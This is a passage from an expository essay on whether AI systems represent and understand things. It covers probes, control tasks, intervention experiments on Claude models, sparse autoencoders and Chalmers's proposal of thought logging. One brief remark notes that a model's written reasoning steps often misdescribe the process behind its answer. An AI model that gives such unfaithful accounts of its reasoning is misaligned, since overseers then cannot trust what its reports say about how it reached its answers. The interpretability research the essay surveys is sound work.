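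Chalmers's solution is to use automata whose states have many separate parts, and to require the physical system to have a separate part for each, with the right causal links between them. A system could still meet this requirement trivially by copying its entire previous state into every part. But a system with three parts would then triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers concludes that no realistic object could do this, but concedes that it is logically possible and that his account needs some further condition to exclude it.

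Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a weaker version of Putnam's result. Over a limited period, every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a particular program, even if it would have done something else with other inputs. Bishop argues that the other inputs don't matter. This has some force against theories of consciousness, since it is odd to suppose that what someone feels now depends on connections in her brain that are not in use. It has much less force against theories of understanding, because a person who understands where the cat is would give a different answer if it had gone somewhere else, while a video of her giving the right answer would still show the same answer.

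According to Preston, Searle's deeper objection was that stricter definitions of computation don't help, because whether something counts as a symbol always depends on an observer. *Searle's Wall* answers that similar reasoning about motion and meaning has consequences that nobody accepts. Chalmers agrees that observers can choose which of several programs to describe a system as running, but points out that their choice doesn't make the description true.

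Requiring the mapping to hold in other circumstances therefore rules out the rock, but it still doesn't show that a system with such a mapping understands anything. A fuel gauge meets the requirement, because its needle varies with the amount of petrol, but it has no understanding of petrol or anything else.

### How a probe gets its label

Researchers often use a probe to map a language model's states onto things in the world. They give the model many inputs and record its internal activity for each one, as a list of numbers h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. They then label each input themselves, for instance as true or false, and train the probe to predict their labels. The simplest kind of probe calculates a score:

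score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The probe outputs "yes" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w₁, …, wₙ and the number b until the outputs match the labels as often as possible. The researchers then test the probe on inputs not used in training.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents truth. In this invented example, she records only two numbers for each sentence:

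| Sentence | h₁ | h₂ | True? | Widely believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catania is in Sicily | 0.9 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| Venus is a planet | 0.8 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Horses are mammals | 0.7 | 0.4 | yes | yes |
| Catania is in Norway | 0.1 | 0.6 | no | no |
| Venus is a volcano | 0.2 | 0.3 | no | no |
| Horses are insects | 0.3 | 0.5 | no | no |

A probe with the score h₁ − 0.5 classifies all six sentences correctly, so she concludes that h₁ represents truth. A colleague labels the same sentences by whether most people believe them, gets the same probe with the same perfect accuracy, and concludes that h₁ represents popular opinion. The recordings give no reason to prefer one conclusion over the other.

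They can compare the labels by adding a sentence on which the two differ, such as "Einstein invented the atomic bomb". Suppose that most people believe it, and that h₁ is 0.8. The colleague's label now fits better. But the researcher can reply that the model has made the same mistake as most people, and that h₁ represents the sentence as true. This is the disjunction problem that Dretske faced with the muddy zebra. To decide whether the model has made an error, they must already know what h₁ is supposed to represent. More sentences would rule out some labels but, as the permutation argument showed, others would always fit equally well.

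### What control tasks add

A probe can also succeed because of what it learned in its own training. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The probe could memorise that "walk" is a verb, without using any information in the model's internal states about the word's role in the sentence.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. The researcher assigns a random label to each word, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains a second probe on these meaningless labels. They defined the selectivity of a probe as:

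selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a probe does almost as well with random labels as with real ones, its success is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn a task as well as on the model's representations. They found that simple probes were more selective than complex ones at similar accuracy, meaning that they did about as well on the real labels but worse on random ones.

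Later researchers questioned how to interpret the score. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that the model's states contain nothing that helps with a control task, but a state that identifies the word provides much of the information the task requires. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has the same label everywhere, so a probe can do well just by memorising labels.

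Researchers can adapt the controls to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which internal states, recorded during step-by-step reasoning, will work when transplanted. Earlier states work more often than later ones, so a probe might succeed just by detecting how far the reasoning had got. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. They scored each probe on how well it separated states that work from states that don't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

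That is good evidence that the probes detected something besides position. But control tasks can't show whether the researcher or her colleague is right about h₁. Their labels agree on all six sentences, so their probes have the same accuracy, and the same selectivity on any control task.

### Changing the states

A probe may also detect something that the model never uses. Researchers can test this by changing the internal state and checking whether the output changes. Chalmers's 2025 paper describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. Probes could detect from the network's activity whether there was a black piece on a given square. When the researchers changed the activity to the pattern for a white piece, the network produced moves that suited a board with a white piece there.

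A change of this kind could also help us interpret h₁. If raising h₁ makes the model more likely to assert a sentence but doesn't affect its answers about what most people believe, that favours "true" over "widely believed". The opposite result would favour the colleague's reading, "widely believed".

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, carried out many such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic, which makes the models, published the work in July 2026. The team developed a method called the Jacobian lens, which calculates a list of numbers v for each word in the model's vocabulary. The word's score for an internal state h is roughly:

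score = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

This resembles a probe, but the team got the weights by measuring how small changes in the state affect the words the model produces, now or later, and averaging the results over 1,000 texts, rather than by using labels that a researcher has attached to the inputs. A high score for "spider" means a state of this kind generally makes the model more likely to produce "spider" at some point.

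In one test, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" scored highly in the model's middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced only the spider component of the internal state with the one for "ant", the model's preferred answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 prompts that needed an unstated intermediate step, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The replacement's answer became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Replacing the intermediate step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than replacing the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the spider component already contains some of the answer "8", because then both replacements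 should take effect at the same depth.

Another experiment compared these components with everything else a probe could detect. For each of 90 prompts, the team averaged the model's activity over other prompts that implied the same intermediate step through different clues. They then split this average into the part the word scores could capture and the rest. The word part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the team also held the word part fixed. So most of the activity associated with a concept had little effect on the answer by itself, even though a probe might have detected the concept in it.

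Even a state that affects some answers may be irrelevant to others. The team gave a model eight short passages, one in Spanish, and set it several tasks. "Spanish" was among the highest-scoring words in every task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe for the language would have succeeded in all three tasks, although the model relied on the state in only the first two.

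These experiments also provide evidence that the model doesn't use a lookup table, at least for some questions. Changing an entry in Block's table would alter the reply to only one conversation. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in several prompts, and the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. The swap was less reliable across a wider range of countries, animals, months and numbers, working in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. It failed most often for concepts that had scored low before the swap.

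Still, the experiments don't show that the spider component is about spiders. It might instead be about the word "spider", which often occurs near "eight" and "legs" in texts. It would be circular, as it was with "Kyoto", to say that the component is about spiders because it makes the model produce "spider", and that the model's "spider" is about spiders because this component produced it. A theorist can avoid the circle if the output word has inherited its reference from human speakers, or if the component has some connection of its own with spiders, but swapping components doesn't test either possibility.

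### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to look beyond single concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, the model might be representing either *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. It also matters whether the model has a state of affairs as a goal, believes it has come about, or is merely supposing it. He therefore proposes thought logging, in which another system would list a model's most important beliefs, goals and probabilities as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move.

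Lewis had set himself a similar task when he tried to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from the physical facts. Chalmers starts from the facts about a computer program, such as its structure, activity and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. To get from these to beliefs and goals, he needs a theory of what gives a state its content. He says that no complete theory exists, but that most of the candidates use one or both of two principles:

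- Information: a state represents something if it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions.
- Use: a state represents something if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

Explaining what an internal state represents by the information it carries works well for perception, as when certain neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. It works less well for concepts like addition or democracy. Explaining these by how the state is used works better, but often fails to settle which of several contents the state has. Many theorists now combine the two approaches.

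Current methods depend on the same principles. Probes rely on information, so they need someone who knows the facts to label the examples. Experiments in which researchers change a state and observe the output rely on use. In one that Chalmers describes, researchers altered a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when the input was about a tower in Rome, the altered model didn't name the Eiffel Tower, so the change hardly amounted to a complete new belief.

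Sparse autoencoders don't need labels in advance. These are networks that re-describe a model's activity using many units, only a few of which are active at once. The largest one in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But the unit also responded to other bridges. A person or a model still has to decide what to call the units, and in this study Claude itself supplied the interpretations. Just under half of the units seemed to have one.

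Another option is to read the steps a model writes down while working on a problem. These steps are already in sentences, so nobody has to label them. But Chalmers notes that they often misdescribe the process that led to the answer and leave out much of it.

Chalmers wants the log to be useful whether or not AI systems have minds, so he counts a thermostat as representing that it is 60 degrees and having the goal that it be 70. This is a sensible way to avoid a dispute that might never end, but it means that even a perfect log wouldn't show that a system understands anything. He treats whether the system has genuine beliefs and desires as a separate question, which the same methods might help to answer.

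The principle about use also needs care if it is to explain content without circularity, because "directed at" is another way of saying "about". Chalmers gives a more precise version for desires, on which a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. This explains desires in terms of beliefs, so either the beliefs must get their content in some other way or the theorist must work out both together, as Lewis did.

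Behaviour alone can't settle both what a system represents and what its goals are, as the example of Ada's milk and ink showed. A probe trained on positions from real games could help settle what a chess program represents about the board, because researchers can see where the pieces are. That would leave fewer goals that could explain the program's moves. Researchers have no comparable way to check a probe when a model gives advice about somebody's marriage.
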